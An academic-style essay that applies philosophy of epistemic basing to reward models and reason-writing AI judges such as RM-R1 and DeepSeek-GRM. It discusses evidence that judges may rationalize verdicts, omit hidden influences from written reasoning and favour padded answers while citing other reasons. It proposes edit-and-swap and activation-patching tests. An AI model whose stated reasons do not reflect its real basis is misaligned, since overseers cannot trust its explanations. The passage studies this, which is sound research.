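An evaluator that changes its preference when Jane keeps no apples behaves as if it assumed that a good answer divides by the number of people who get apples. Nobody stated this assumption to it, so if it has the assumption at all, the assumption is in its weights. Human vision relies on similar assumptions. A grey disc that is lighter at the top looks like a bump, and the same disc turned upside down looks like a dent, because the visual system processes shading as if light came from above. Most people who see the bump have never thought about this. If the assumption about light is still one of their reasons for believing there is a bump, then the assumptions in a reward model's weights could be among its reasons for a verdict.

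### Why the assumption is not evidence

In *Unconscious Evidence*, Lyons argues that the visual system's assumption that light comes from above is not a reason. He uses "evidence" to mean the grounds that a belief is based on, which are only one of the things that can justify it. Reliability may also help to justify a belief, but it isn't evidence for it.

Suppose Omar sees that a doorbell sticks out from the wall. He has recently read, in a newspaper he has every reason to trust, that most objects around us get most of their light from below, reflected off the ground. The article is wrong, and Omar has no idea that vision depends on the direction of light. In his case, Lyons's argument runs as follows:

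1. A state is part of the evidence for a belief only if it helps to cause the belief.
2. An unjustified belief cannot justify another belief.
3. The assumption that light comes from above helps to cause Omar's belief that the doorbell sticks out.
4. Omar has good grounds to doubt the assumption, so as a belief of his it would be unjustified.
5. His belief about the doorbell is justified all the same.
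6. So the assumption is not part of the evidence that justifies his belief.

The first step requires only that a state make some causal contribution to the belief, even if the belief would have existed without it. The visual assumption meets this requirement, but Lyons still rejects it because Omar's belief is justified whether or not the assumption is.

One might reply that the assumption is like an experience. Many philosophers think that experiences can justify beliefs even though they are neither justified nor unjustified themselves. The second step doesn't rule that out. Lyons answers that an experience can stop justifying a belief. If you learn that the lamps in a shop make everything look red, the way a shirt looks no longer justifies you in believing that it is red. Omar's article contradicts the assumption about light, but his belief about the doorbell is still justified.

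This answer works only because Omar doesn't know how the assumption affects what he sees, and Lyons limits his claim to such perceivers. If Omar learned that his visual system assumes that light comes from above, the article would give him a reason to distrust his eyes. The shopper's case is slightly different because she already knows that she is judging the shirt by its look. But ignorance gives no such protection in another of Lyons's examples.

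### Unconscious beliefs that are evidence

Lyons doesn't rule out the assumption about light on the grounds that it is unconscious. In an example he takes from Thomas Senor, you look at the sky and think "What a beautiful sunset!" You can't tell a sunset from a sunrise by looking, but you know it is evening, even though you aren't thinking about the time. If you weren't justified in believing it was evening, you wouldn't be justified in believing this was a sunset.

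In Lyons's example, he is in the house and has left the top of his Jeep down. He hears a sound on the roof and is immediately alarmed that the seats are getting wet, without consciously thinking that it is raining or that the top is down. But he wouldn't be alarmed if he knew the Jeep was in the garage, and if his belief that the top is down were unjustified, his belief that the seats are getting wet would be unjustified too.

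In both examples an unconscious belief helps to cause the conclusion, and the conclusion is justified only if the unconscious belief is. Lyons needs both facts, because one belief can depend on another for its justification without being based on it. Your belief that there is a chair in front of you is justified only if you are justified in believing that there is a physical object there. But you don't base it on the belief about the physical object, which plays no part in causing it.

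Lyons's example about job applications is the closest to a reward model. He imagines reading several and finding that one candidate seems unqualified, though he can't say what in her résumé makes her seem so. If an unconscious prejudice about her ethnic group is responsible, he says, his conclusion is less justified, even though he doesn't know the prejudice influenced him. Omar's ignorance protects his belief, but Lyons's ignorance doesn't protect his conclusion about the candidate, so something other than ignorance must keep the assumption about light from being evidence. According to Lyons, the prejudice is a belief of the person, while the assumption about light belongs only to a system inside the person.

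### The marks of a subpersonal state

Lyons's small daughter has a visual system that treats neighbouring points on the retina as probably showing things at about the same distance. She doesn't assume this herself. She lacks the concepts, and if she had them she might not find the principle plausible. Lyons describes several marks that set such states apart from a person's own beliefs:

- Encapsulation. The person's other beliefs don't affect the assumption. Someone who knows that the only lamp is on the floor still sees bumps and dents as if it were overhead.
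- Opacity. The person can't discover the assumption by introspection.
- Slow training. The assumption changes only through a great many examples. By contrast, Lyons had to hear only once that David Bowie had died.
- No tension. The person can believe the opposite without feeling any conflict or any pressure to revise either view.

Lyons uses the last mark to pick out a person's own beliefs. He starts with any conscious belief and adds every belief that, if it conflicted with the first, would prompt the person to reduce the conflict, for example by revising one of them, looking for more evidence or inventing an excuse. He then does the same for each added belief until there are no more to add. Lyons calls the relation linking these beliefs "doesn't like to conflict", and admits that the name is a placeholder until someone understands the relation better.

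Prejudice is a hard case because it is also opaque and often takes long repetition to form. Lyons thinks repetition is needed here because the person's own beliefs resist the prejudice. A racist uncle's remarks about ethnic groups can slowly affect his nephew, but he could say thousands of times that light comes from below without changing how his nephew sees.

Lyons suggests that the marks occur together because perceptual systems store their assumptions as a neural network does. In a network, each input changes the activity of the units, while the weights of the connections stay the same and determine the output. He holds that all the weights together store all the assumptions, so no particular group of weights contains the assumption that light comes from above. Other systems therefore can't look up the assumptions, and no one can add a fact just by stating it. If a network that recognizes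 cats is then trained only on mice, it will usually lose its ability to recognize cats, because nearly every weight changes. To recognize both, it has to learn in small steps and keep training on cats. Lyons concludes that assumptions stored in this way are subpersonal.

### Testing the marks on a reward model

A scalar reward model is a network too, so his conclusion should apply to it. Several reward models have behaved as if they assumed that longer answers are better, and we can check this assumption against each score they give.

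The slow training of a reward model fits the comparison with the visual system well, since each of many thousands of preference pairs changes the weights only slightly. Engineers can also weaken an assumption in one step, as Fein and colleagues did with wordiness, but that is more like an operation on the visual system than like learning a fact.

Opacity also applies to the model, because no part of it reports the assumptions built into its weights. Researchers have to infer them from its behaviour or internal activity. Lyons's claim that every assumption is spread through all the weights is less certain, because when Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of one safety feature, most other scores hardly moved.

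Encapsulation is more complicated, because the visual system is encapsulated from beliefs that the person stores elsewhere, and a reward model on its own has no separate store of beliefs. But its prompt can contain general information as well as a question. If a prompt asks for one sentence and length immediately stops raising the score, the assumption that longer answers are better isn't encapsulated from the prompt. Some evaluators that write out their reasons do take new instructions at once. The assumption is still encapsulated from anything outside the text, such as the developers' knowledge that long answers won too often in training.

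To test for tension, suppose that the training data contain the same pair of answers twice, with opposite preferences. If g is the difference between the two scores, the loss for the two records together is

L = −log σ(g) − log σ(−g)

This is smallest when g is 0, at about 1.39, and rises to about 2.25 when g is 2. Training therefore draws the two scores together, as if to reduce a conflict, but the training program makes this adjustment and stops when training ends. After that the model may favour long answers about cookery and short ones about gardening, and nothing in it will react to the difference. The only reason its preferences can't run in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, is that each answer gets a single number.

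The assumption about length therefore has most of Lyons's marks. It also differs from the nephew's prejudice, because the model had no contrary beliefs. But one of Lyons's contrasts is hard to apply to a language model. The uncle can't change his nephew's vision by talking to him, because vision doesn't learn from what people say. A language model does learn from text, so thousands of sentences asserting that long answers are better could change its weights, as could thousands of comparisons that the longer answer won.

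Lyons's argument about networks concerns their weights, so it leaves open whether a reward model's activity could supply a reason, for example by representing that the answer it is scoring divides by three.

### The ball that went through the wall

On the traditional view, perceptions can justify beliefs but can't themselves be justified or unjustified. They are, in BonJour's phrase, "unjustified justifiers". In *The Epistemic Role of Core Cognition*, Zoe Jenkin (2020) argues that some states on the border between perception and belief don't fit this view. She relies on a principle she calls Reasons-then-Status: if a mental state is based on epistemic reasons (roughly, reasons that bear on what is true), it is justified or unjustified. If the principle is right, a verdict could be justified even if it isn't a belief.

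Her example is the largely innate object system that psychologists such as Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke have studied in infants. When something moves as an object typically does, the system represents it as solid, bounded, and likely to fall if unsupported. Stahl and Feigenson showed 11-month-olds a ball that seemed to pass through a wall, and a truck that seemed to drive off a ledge without falling. The infants looked surprised and preferred exploring these toys to ones that had behaved normally. They banged the ball, as if to test whether it was solid, and dropped the truck, as if to test whether it would fall.

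Jenkin describes the infant's representation of the ball as the result of three steps:

1. Input: this thing has certain features of shape and movement.
2. Constraint: things with those features are solid.
3. Output: this thing is solid.

She argues that the output is based on the input and the constraint. She gives no complete theory of basing, but takes it to be a response to reasons because of the support they provide or seem to provide. Like Siegel, she contrasts basing with mere association. She also contrasts it with a case in which someone believes p and "if p then q", but comes to believe q because of a bang on the head. The object system represents something as solid only when the features that indicate an object are present, and this representation then guides what the infant does.

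This match between rule and support is probably not enough for basing. A pocket calculator's answers also follow from its inputs, because its designers built it that way, and evolution may have done the same for the object system. Jenkin has further evidence in the infant's behaviour, since banging the ball looks like a sensible response to a puzzle. Neither a calculator nor a scalar reward model does anything similar.

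Jenkin then considers features of the object system that might seem to rule out basing, and usually replies that ordinary beliefs can have them too. An experienced pilot may judge the right angle for a landing without being able to state the principles she relies on. People can also reason from a premise they aren't aware of seeing. In an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues, participants read "If there is a 2, there is a 4", and then "There is a 2" flashed for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for them to notice. They were quicker to identify a 4 afterwards. Flashing "There is a 4" did not make them quicker to identify a 2, which it should have done if they had merely associated the two numbers.

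One objection is that the system ignores most of what a person knows. Jenkin replies that a belief can be unjustified because it rests on too few of someone's reasons. Her example is a person who believes that global warming is a hoax because of what she hears on Fox News, even though she also accepts scientific evidence of rising temperatures. But that person could have used the evidence, whereas the object system can't use beliefs from outside. Jenkin therefore adds the example of a module for detecting cheats, which some psychologists think people have. Its automatic judgement that a 16-year-old with a beer is breaking a rule seems justified.

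Lyons could accept that the judgement is justified. He thinks a belief is *basic*, meaning it needs no support from other beliefs, if and only if it is the output of a module. So the example doesn't show whether the judgement is based on reasons or is justified without them.

Rules that exist only in the way a system works, as a reward model's probably do, raise a similar difficulty. Jenkin compares pilots who all judge correctly that a certain angle is right. The one with ten years' experience is better justified than the one who has just qualified, and an amateur who relies on poor rules and gets lucky isn't justified at all. She infers that unstated rules contribute to justification as reasons do. A reliabilist can explain the same differences by saying that the better pilots' rules are more reliable. But Jenkin also points out that although the rule is unstated, the infant's system explicitly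 represents the input, so at least part of the reason is explicit.

Her account suggests a test for the case of Jane's apples. Researchers could leave the question as it is and use activation patching to change only the model's representation of how many people get apples, from three to two. If the model still gave dividing by three a high score, it would have associated that step with success without taking account of why it was correct.

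### Chess masters and retraining

A critic may say that the object system doesn't really respond to reasons, because its constraints hardly change. In *Perceptual Learning and Reasons-Responsiveness*, Jenkin uses chess to answer this objection for perception. Masters who look at a board for five seconds can reconstruct it much better than beginners, but they lose this advantage when the pieces are in random positions. They seem to see groups of pieces that form a possible move, such as a double attack, and so have fewer items to remember.

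Jenkin divides the process into two stages. While learning, the player repeatedly sees pieces in certain positions and believes that a certain move is available. From these experiences and beliefs, her visual system gradually stores a rule that groups pieces in those positions. Later, the system applies the rule to a new board, and she sees the group at once. If she had learned a version of chess in which bishops move only sideways, she would see different groups.

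Jenkin accepts that a state can be based on epistemic reasons only if the mechanism behind it responds to the agent's own epistemic reasons. New reasons must therefore be able to change how the mechanism works. In her everyday example, a baker plans a rhubarb pie for her cousin, learns that the cousin only pretends to like rhubarb, and decides on blueberry instead. The chess player's visual system changes much more slowly, but it does change as her experience supports new rules.

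Retraining a reward model also changes a mechanism in response to evidence. If annotators stop preferring long answers to short ones that are just as good, training on their new preference pairs will weaken the model's assumption about length. But this differs from chess in two important ways.

The player learns from her own experiences and beliefs, whereas the record of which answer won enters only the loss, which the training program calculates outside the network. The network reads the answers one at a time and doesn't need to represent which one someone preferred. Jenkin says that responding to facts outside the agent is not enough to make them the agent's reasons, since even digestion responds to the fact that celery is fibrous. By her standard, the records are not the model's own reasons. They might be the reasons of a larger system that includes the training program and stores the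 records.

It is also unclear whether training is more than association. Someone who always eats a doughnut on the ferry will come to think of doughnuts whenever they think of ferries, and Jenkin doesn't count that as responding to a reason. She allows that more sophisticated models of association may count, such as Rescorla and Wagner's, in which learning depends on how far an outcome differs from what the learner expected. Reward model training has this feature, since an unexpected preference changes the weights more than an expected one. But training responds to support for predictions about annotators' choices, and those choices may be poor evidence of quality.

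When Shi and colleagues reversed the preferences in their training data, the resulting model was much worse at judging safety. This doesn't show that training fails to respond to reasons. A student who trusts a bad chess teacher also learns to see the wrong groups of pieces, and she is still responding to reasons, though misleading ones.

Once developers stop training a model, its weights no longer change, so it resembles the infant's object system more than the chess player's vision. Jenkin doesn't defend the condition about responding to new reasons, and in her earlier article she argued that a system with fixed constraints can still base its outputs on reasons. Someone who accepts that argument about infants can't deny that a reward model bases its verdicts on reasons just because it has stopped learning.

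### Neurons and reasons

In *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*, Moore (2023) defends a view that seems to exclude all of this. He holds that basing is a psychological relation between mental states, in which the reasons cause the belief because of the way they support it. In one of his cases, taken from George Pappas, a volunteer is working out where a piece of a jigsaw puzzle goes. Technicians have wired up his brain, and just before he reaches the answer, they produce the correct belief in him. He has good reasons for the belief, but they didn't cause it.

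Moore thinks ordinary brain processes can't be the basis of a belief either, because reasons consist of beliefs that stand in logical relations, and sodium ions flowing into a neuron don't. People can also usually find and revise their reasons, but they can't find the chemicals in their neurons by introspection.

The first of these arguments has a narrow conclusion, as Moore makes clear. He accepts that brain processes may *realize* reasons, meaning that having the reason may consist in having a brain in a certain state. McCain takes the same view. Likewise, multiplying a reward model's hidden state by a list of weights is not a reason for a verdict, but the hidden state might realize one. The model's developers also differ from the technicians, because they shaped its weights in advance but don't step in to produce each score.

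Moore's introspection requirement would exclude more. He allows for unconscious reasons, but only if the person could in principle become aware of them. A scalar reward model can't become aware of anything it relied on, and an infant can't discover the constraints of her object system. If Jenkin is right about the pilot and the flashed premise, this requirement is too strong. Being able to become aware of one's reasons helps one correct mistakes, but that doesn't make it part of what basing is.

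### Value below the personal level

Carter and Rupert, in *Epistemic Value in the Subpersonal Vale*, defend the importance of subpersonal processes in a different way. They start from a puzzle about why knowledge is better than mere true belief. A good cup of coffee tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine, so it is unclear why a true belief should be any better for having come from a reliable process.

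Erik Olsson answers that reliably formed beliefs last longer, and so keep helping people act successfully. When a source keeps producing errors, people come to doubt what they learned from it earlier, including the parts that were true. To do this, they have to keep track of where their beliefs came from. Carter and Rupert review many experiments which suggest that people do this badly. For example, people are more likely to judge a sentence true if they have seen it before, even when they know it is false.

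Carter and Rupert think that subpersonal processes may do some of this instead. In the Iowa Gambling Task, people draw cards from several decks. In a good deck, ten cards out of eleven pay $50 and the other loses $250, an average gain of about $23 a card. In a bad deck, ten pay $100 and the other loses $1,250, an average loss of about $23. People begin to favour the good decks, and show bodily signs of alarm when they reach for the bad ones, before they are aware of any difference. Carter and Rupert admit that such evidence is limited, and conclude only that if Olsson's answer works at all, it works at the subpersonal level.

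They also compare a belief to a home that stays pleasant only if someone maintains it. Much of a belief's maintenance is subpersonal, as when sleep fits new memories in with old ones. This is hard to extend to a scalar reward model, which keeps no verdicts to maintain. The comparison better fits a product that uses two reward models and gradually relies more on the one whose choices users reject less often. That product would be tracking its sources much as the card players do, without needing a belief about which source is better.

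Even if Carter and Rupert are right that subpersonal processes can make a person's belief better, they have not shown that subpersonal states have reasons. Lyons can accept their claim, since he allows a visual assumption to contribute to reliability without being evidence.

### Subpersonal relative to what?

A state is subpersonal in relation to a larger system that contains it. The assumption that light comes from above is subpersonal because it is a state of Omar's visual system, and Omar has beliefs of his own that don't affect it. Whether a reward model's states are subpersonal therefore depends on what contains the model and whether that larger system has beliefs.

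Suppose an assistant drafts sixteen answers and shows the user the one that a reward model scores highest. The assistant also has beliefs, which it checks for contradictions and corrects, and it believes that length is no sign of quality. The reward model gives longer answers higher scores anyway. The reward model is then to the assistant roughly what the visual system is to Omar, and Lyons's argument carries over. The reward model's assumption about length is not evidence for the assistant's belief that the chosen answer is the best. That belief could still be justified as the output of a reliable module, provided that the reward model is reliable at choosing among sixteen drafts. But if the assistant learned that the reward model relied on length, its own belief about length would give it a reason to doubt the choice, as Omar would doubt his eyes.

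Many products have no such store. A short program that generates sixteen drafts and picks the one with the highest score has nothing that resists conflict, so it is not a person-level believer in Lyons's sense. The reward model is part of that program, but calling its states subpersonal would be misleading because the program has no personal level.

Lyons's argument about Omar also doesn't apply to a reward model that runs alone, because its fourth and fifth steps require someone who has grounds to doubt the assumption and whose belief remains justified. So it doesn't show that the model's assumptions aren't evidence. His positive theory still gives reason to think they aren't, because it counts only an agent's own beliefs as evidence. His procedure for finding those beliefs starts with a conscious belief, and nothing suggests that a scalar reward model has one.

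Drayson reports a looser usage among cognitive scientists, on which any individual cognitive system has a personal level. On that usage, we could start the procedure with the verdict instead and look for states that adjust when they conflict with it. There are none, because the network computes the score last and keeps nothing afterwards. The verdict would be the only member of the set, and Lyons would have to treat it as basic, justified by something other than reasons if it is justified at all. Jenkin could treat the same verdict as based on reasons, if the model's representations of the question and the answer produced it because of what they support. But she too needs an individual to whom the verdict belongs, because she thinks justified and unjustified states reflect well or badly on the one who has them.

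## A judge that writes its reasons before it scores

A scalar reward model outputs a number without explaining it. A *reason-writing judge* is a language model that writes an assessment, such as "Step 3 is wrong, so B is better", before it gives its score or preference. This assessment presents the fault in step 3 as support for the conclusion, so it appears to meet the requirement of a doxastic account of basing. However, the judge might have preferred B whatever it had written about step 3.

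### From prompt to verdict

A reason-writing judge keeps the final layer that developers remove from a scalar reward model, so it still produces text one token at a time. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that receives a question and two answers, with instructions to first classify the question as reasoning or chat. For a reasoning question, such as one about maths or code, the judge solves the problem itself, compares both answers with its own solution, and then picks A or B. For a chat question, it writes a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria, justifies its choice of criteria, and uses them to compare the answers before giving its verdict.

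When RM-R1 compared two answers about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, it gave accuracy a weight of 40 per cent, comprehensiveness 30, clarity 20 and helpfulness 10. It wrote that correct information is crucial in medicine, and chose the answer it had judged more accurate. A version that had not been trained to imitate examples of good reasoning chose the other answer, which it described as relevant and well organized.

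Each token depends on everything before it. If q is the prompt with both answers, and t₁ to tₙ are the tokens that the judge writes, the probability of the whole text is

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁ | q) × P(t₂ | q, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | q, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The verdict comes at the end, so its probability can depend on the assessment. It can also depend directly on q, because the question and both answers are still in the input.

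*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM, which writes its own principles and a critique, then gives each answer a score from 1 to 10. A judge's criteria may also come from people or from another model, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). Researchers often use a general-purpose model as the judge without further training. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), for example, prompts DeepSeek V4 Flash to write a brief rationale and then give two scores from 0 to 5, choosing the lower score when uncertain.

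### How developers train such judges

Chen and colleagues trained RM-R1 in two stages. They first gave strong language models, such as OpenAI's o3, pairs of answers with the recorded preference and asked for reasoning that justified it. RM-R1 learned to imitate about 8,700 of these justifications. In the second stage, it wrote its own assessments and received a reward of 1 if its verdict matched the recorded preference and −1 if it didn't.

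Liu and colleagues first trained DeepSeek-GRM on existing models' attempts at judging, after discarding those that led to the wrong verdict. For some items they told the model in advance which answer was best, and the critiques it then wrote sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. A second stage of training again rewarded DeepSeek-GRM only for reaching the right verdict.

RM-R1 therefore learned its style of assessment from rationalizations, meaning texts whose writers already knew the verdict they had to defend. This doesn't show that RM-R1 rationalizes too, since a student can learn to solve equations from worked solutions by teachers who knew the answers. But a sound assessment gets no more reward than a poor one that precedes the same verdict.

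*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) proposes scoring how well the judge's reasons match those that people gave, and multiplying that score by the reward for the verdict. A right verdict whose reasons score 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6, and a wrong verdict gets 0. This should improve the reasons judges write, but it can't ensure that the verdict depends on them, because a judge could learn to list the reasons people give while reaching its verdict in some other way.

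### What the writing adds to accuracy

Chen and colleagues compared versions of a judge with 32 billion parameters. The version trained to give only a verdict averaged 77.4 per cent on three benchmarks, and RM-R1 averaged 81.2. RM-R1 gained 7.1 percentage points on one benchmark, 3.7 on another and 0.5 on the third. When both kinds of training used the same set of about 9,000 examples, the averages were 76.6 without written reasoning and 79.2 with it. Some of this gain may come from knowledge that the stronger models put into their texts. But in a separate test, a smaller judge became more accurate as Chen and colleagues raised the limit on how much it could write from 512 tokens to 8,192.

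The results for DeepSeek-GRM are less one-sided. It averaged 69.9 per cent, compared with 67.5 when it wrote no principles and 68.6 for a scalar model built from the same language model. But on a benchmark of tasks with checkable answers, it scored 59.8 per cent and the scalar model scored 66.7. RM-R1 did much better on such tasks, with one version reaching 91.8 per cent on maths problems where the previous best judge had reached 73. The benchmarks differ, but RM-R1 probably did better because it solves each problem itself before looking for faults in the solutions it is given.

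None of these figures shows that a verdict is based on the reasons in the assessment. Every extra token gives the network more computation, so writing an assessment could improve verdicts even if they did not depend on the stated reasons.

### What "so" commits a judge to

Leite cites Judith Thomson's 1965 argument that a person who says "p, so q" must believe that p is a reason for q. Without that belief, she wrote, the person is at best guessing and the "so" is out of place. If the same is true of a judge, its sentence about step 3 shows that it has this meta-belief, which a scalar model seems to lack.

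Thomson's inference is much safer when applied to people than to language models. A model was trained on many arguments in which "so" follows the statement of a fault, and it could write the word just because of that training. Leite lets a sincerely cited reason count as a basis, but it is hard to say what sincerity would be in a judge. At the least, the fault the judge cites should make some difference to its verdict.

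RM-R1's rubric is a better candidate for a meta-belief than the word "so" just before the verdict, because it sets out which features count, and how much, before the comparison begins. It could then work like Leite's inference principles rather than as one more premise. Ye would also require the rubric to explain why a feature of an answer affects the verdict. On Tolliver's account, even an assessment that had no effect on the verdict could be its basis, if the judge believed the assessment and met the account's other conditions.

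### The edit-and-swap test

When a judge's written assessment agrees with its verdict, the two could be related in three ways. The assessment may cause the verdict. The two may share a cause, as when the judge detects the fault in step 3 and that detection separately produces the written criticism and the preference. Or the assessment may rationalize a verdict the network had reached before it wrote anything.

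An experimenter can investigate this by keeping the question and the answers fixed and changing the assessment. Suppose a judge assessing answers about Jane's apples writes, "The second answer leaves Jane out." The experimenter stops the judge before it gives a verdict, then deletes that sentence, changes it to "The first answer counts someone twice", or replaces it with a sentence from another assessment. The judge then continues from the altered text. If the verdict changes to match the new text, it depends on what the assessment says.

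If the verdict stays the same, the experimenter needs to run a second experiment. They find a state that predicts the verdict before the judge starts writing, alter it by activation patching, and let the judge write as usual.

| Relation | Change the text | Change the early leaning |
|---|---|---|
| The text drives the verdict | The verdict changes | Neither changes |
| They share a cause | The verdict stays the same | Only the verdict changes |
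| The text rationalizes the verdict | The verdict stays the same | Both change |

Real judges may combine these relations. Suppose that a judge's margin in favour of answer A is

m = t + 2d

where t is 1 if the assessment favours A and −1 if it favours B, and d is the difference in quality that the network detects directly from the answers. For a clear case with d = 1, reversing the assessment lowers the margin from 3 to 1. The probability of choosing A falls from 0.95 to 0.73, but A remains the likelier verdict. For a close case with d = 0.2, the same reversal lowers the margin from 1.4 to −0.6 and the probability from 0.80 to 0.35. The assessment has the same influence in both cases, but an experimenter who counted only changed verdicts would find it in one and miss it in the other.

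A judge may also ignore a false edit because it is judging well. If someone slipped a false sentence into a human examiner's notes, a good examiner would look at the script again and cross the sentence out. If a reason is deleted instead, the network may still work it out without writing it. Swapping in an assessment that the same judge wrote on another occasion, when it preferred the other answer, is a fairer test than either, since the judge could have produced that text.

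### Experiments on judges

Liu and colleagues built their own version of CLoud, a judge that writes a critique but outputs its score as a separate number. They ran it several times on the same answers, which is close to swapping one critique for another. The critiques changed a great deal, but the scores hardly varied. Adding up eight scores for each answer raised accuracy only from 68.5 to 68.8 per cent, compared with a rise from 67.9 to 70.6 for DeepSeek-GRM. So CLoud's critiques seem to have had little influence on its scores. The evidence would be stronger if Liu and colleagues had checked that the critiques disagreed about which answer was better, and not only in their wording.

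They also replaced the principles that a judge writes for itself with sets written by GPT-4o, keeping only those that had led GPT-4o to the right scores. Gemma, which had not been trained as a judge, scored 59.1 per cent on difficult chat questions without principles, 64.0 with its own and 68.0 with the selected ones. So text that comes before a verdict can change it. But because they used the right verdicts to select the principles, some principles may have hinted at the answer.

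Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, changed labels instead of assessments. Five small judges compared pairs of summaries that the same language model had written as paraphrases of each other. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older method. The judges first gave a verdict with the labels reversed, then saw the true labels. They changed their verdicts in 76 to 85 per cent of cases even though the texts were the same, so the labels had a large effect.

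The prompt for these judges asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation could not have produced the verdict. A second prompt told the judges to write notes on each summary, with quotations, and then score the summaries from the notes alone. With this prompt, verdicts changed in only 5 to 22 per cent of cases. Part of the improvement comes from ties, since the judges called 82 to 94 per cent of near-identical pairs equal. That is the right verdict for paraphrases, but it also limits how much labels can affect the verdicts.

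Writing by criteria did not protect judges from being swayed by padding. When Tapwal and colleagues padded a summary with redundant text, judges told to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency moved towards the padded version more than judges without these criteria. The explanations from judges given the criteria reflected the padding in 48 to 70 per cent of cases, compared with 15 to 26 per cent for judges that wrote notes first, which suggests that a judge may favour length while giving detail as its reason.

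Telling the judge to use only its notes doesn't guarantee that it bases its verdict on them, because the summaries are still in the prompt. A developer could guarantee this by giving the notes, without the summaries, to a fresh copy of the judge. The first copy might still have written one-sided notes to suit an early preference, but the second would have no other information about the summaries.

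Other research compares the quality of a judge's written reasons with the quality of its verdicts. *R-Align* (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to find right verdicts with unsound rationales. On three benchmarks, the rates were 36.7 to 62.4 per cent for the judge RRM-32B and 20.1 to 40.0 per cent for Qwen3-14B. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found the same mismatch often in judges but very rarely in models solving maths problems. A judge choosing between two answers on poor grounds will still be right about half the time, but a maths problem has many possible wrong answers, so unsound reasoning is much less likely to reach the right one.

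*R-Align* concludes that RRM-32B often relies on unreliable heuristics. The figures fit that conclusion, but they don't show whether the judge bases its verdicts on the reasons it writes. A verdict can be based on an unsound rationale and still happen to be right.

### Swapping the reasoning of a language model

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) directly varied the evidence given to models, although the models were answering questions rather than acting as judges. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with several kinds of supporting text. On school maths problems, GPT-4o got 24 per cent right without any support and 97 per cent with a correct explanation. Its accuracy fell below the unsupported level, to 19.5 per cent, with an explanation taken from a different problem, and to 16.5 per cent with one full of false statements.

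GPT-4o got 94 per cent of general-knowledge questions right without support, and false statements lowered this only to 86 per cent. The text had the most influence where the model did poorly without it, as in the toy judge's close cases. A judge's assessment may similarly matter more for a long proof than for an obviously rude reply, but this is an inference from older models reading explanations they had not written.

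One condition in Kim and colleagues' study shows a weakness in simple edits. They gave the models explanations with faulty reasoning but the right final answer. GPT-3.5 then got 84.3 per cent of the maths problems right and GPT-4o 54 per cent, far more than either did alone. Both models must often have taken the answer from the end of the text without needing the reasoning before it. A judge could likewise take its score from a sentence such as "so B is better". To show that the stated fault matters, an experimenter should edit the sentence about step 3 and remove any sentence that names the winner.

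Tapwal and colleagues also cite evidence that language models leave influences out of their written reasoning. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that hidden cues affected models' answers but didn't appear in their explanations. Researchers at Anthropic later found that reasoning models also often failed to mention hints that had clearly influenced them. So a written assessment can lead to a verdict and still leave out part of what the verdict depends on.

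### When good actions and good explanations come apart

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues that the outputs of language models systematically lack proper basing. He had a language model try to improve computer programs and the training of neural networks, and explain each change it made. He recorded how often the changes helped and how often measurements fitted the explanations.

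For the programs, 72 per cent of the changes helped but only 41 per cent of the explanations fitted, probably because a program's speed depends on events inside the processor that the model had no access to. For neural networks, the model had access to most of the information it needed, and 90 per cent of the explanations fitted, but only 60 per cent of the changes helped.

His argument can be set out as follows:

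1. An action is properly based on an explanation only if the agent acts because of that explanation.
2. With programs, the model often succeeds although its explanation is wrong.
3. With neural networks, it often fails although its explanation is right.
4. So its actions do not come from its explanations.
5. So its outputs lack proper basing.

The fourth step doesn't follow. Whether an action comes from an explanation doesn't depend on whether the explanation is true or the action works. A doctor who correctly diagnoses an infection and prescribes an antibiotic that fails has still acted on her diagnosis. Someone who reads a mistaken forecast of rain and takes an umbrella because of it has acted on the forecast, even if she ends up glad to have the umbrella for shade.

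Chacón Sartori's own examples can be read this way. In one, the model proposed a change meant to reduce failed look-ups in the processor's cache, its fast local memory. The program ran up to 1.3 per cent faster, but the rate of failed look-ups stayed the same. The model's explanation of why the change worked was wrong, but it may still have been the model's reason for making the change. In another, the model correctly saw that a neural network's training had become unstable because its gradients had grown too large. It then limited their size, which was an obvious response to the diagnosis even though the network's error rose by 52 per cent.

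The percentages also don't show whether the explanations are connected to the changes. The change succeeded in 72 per cent of cases and the explanation fitted in 41 per cent, so both could have happened together in anywhere from 13 to 41 per cent. Even the exact overlap would only show whether the two tend to occur together. To find out whether the explanation produced the change, someone would have to edit the explanation and see whether the model then did something else.

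Chacón Sartori acknowledges that two tasks can only show that this pattern is possible, and that a measurement may fit an explanation by coincidence. He also reports that longer feedback made the model perform worse, and takes this as further evidence that the model doesn't base its outputs on what it has learned. But a person given too many notes may also get distracted and do worse, while still relying on some of them.

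People's explanations don't always match their actions either. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed that healthy people often invent plausible reasons for their choices. This suggests that their choices sometimes have a different basis from the one they give. Few philosophers would conclude that these people never base a choice on a reason.

Chacón Sartori accepts that an experienced craftsman's actions can have a proper basis that the craftsman can't put into words. He contrasts this with language models, which always have an explanation ready. But he also suggests that the model succeeded with programs because its training had given it sound rules of thumb. If so, it may resemble a craftsman who has a real basis for what he does but gives a false account of it. His results show that a stated reason may not be the real one, or may not be sound, but they don't show that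 there is no basis at all. How far a judge bases its verdict on its written assessment probably varies from verdict to verdict, and a single verdict may rest partly on the assessment and partly on something the assessment leaves out.

### Giving the judge a new rubric

A scalar reward model's assumptions change only through long training, which is one of Lyons's marks of a subpersonal state. A judge can respond to a new rubric at once. Suppose that RM-R1's rubric for the medical question came with marks out of ten:

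| Criterion | Original weight | New weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 10% | 6 | 9 |
| Comprehensiveness | 30% | 40% | 8 | 7 |
| Clarity | 20% | 40% | 8 | 7 |
| Helpfulness | 10% | 10% | 7 | 8 |
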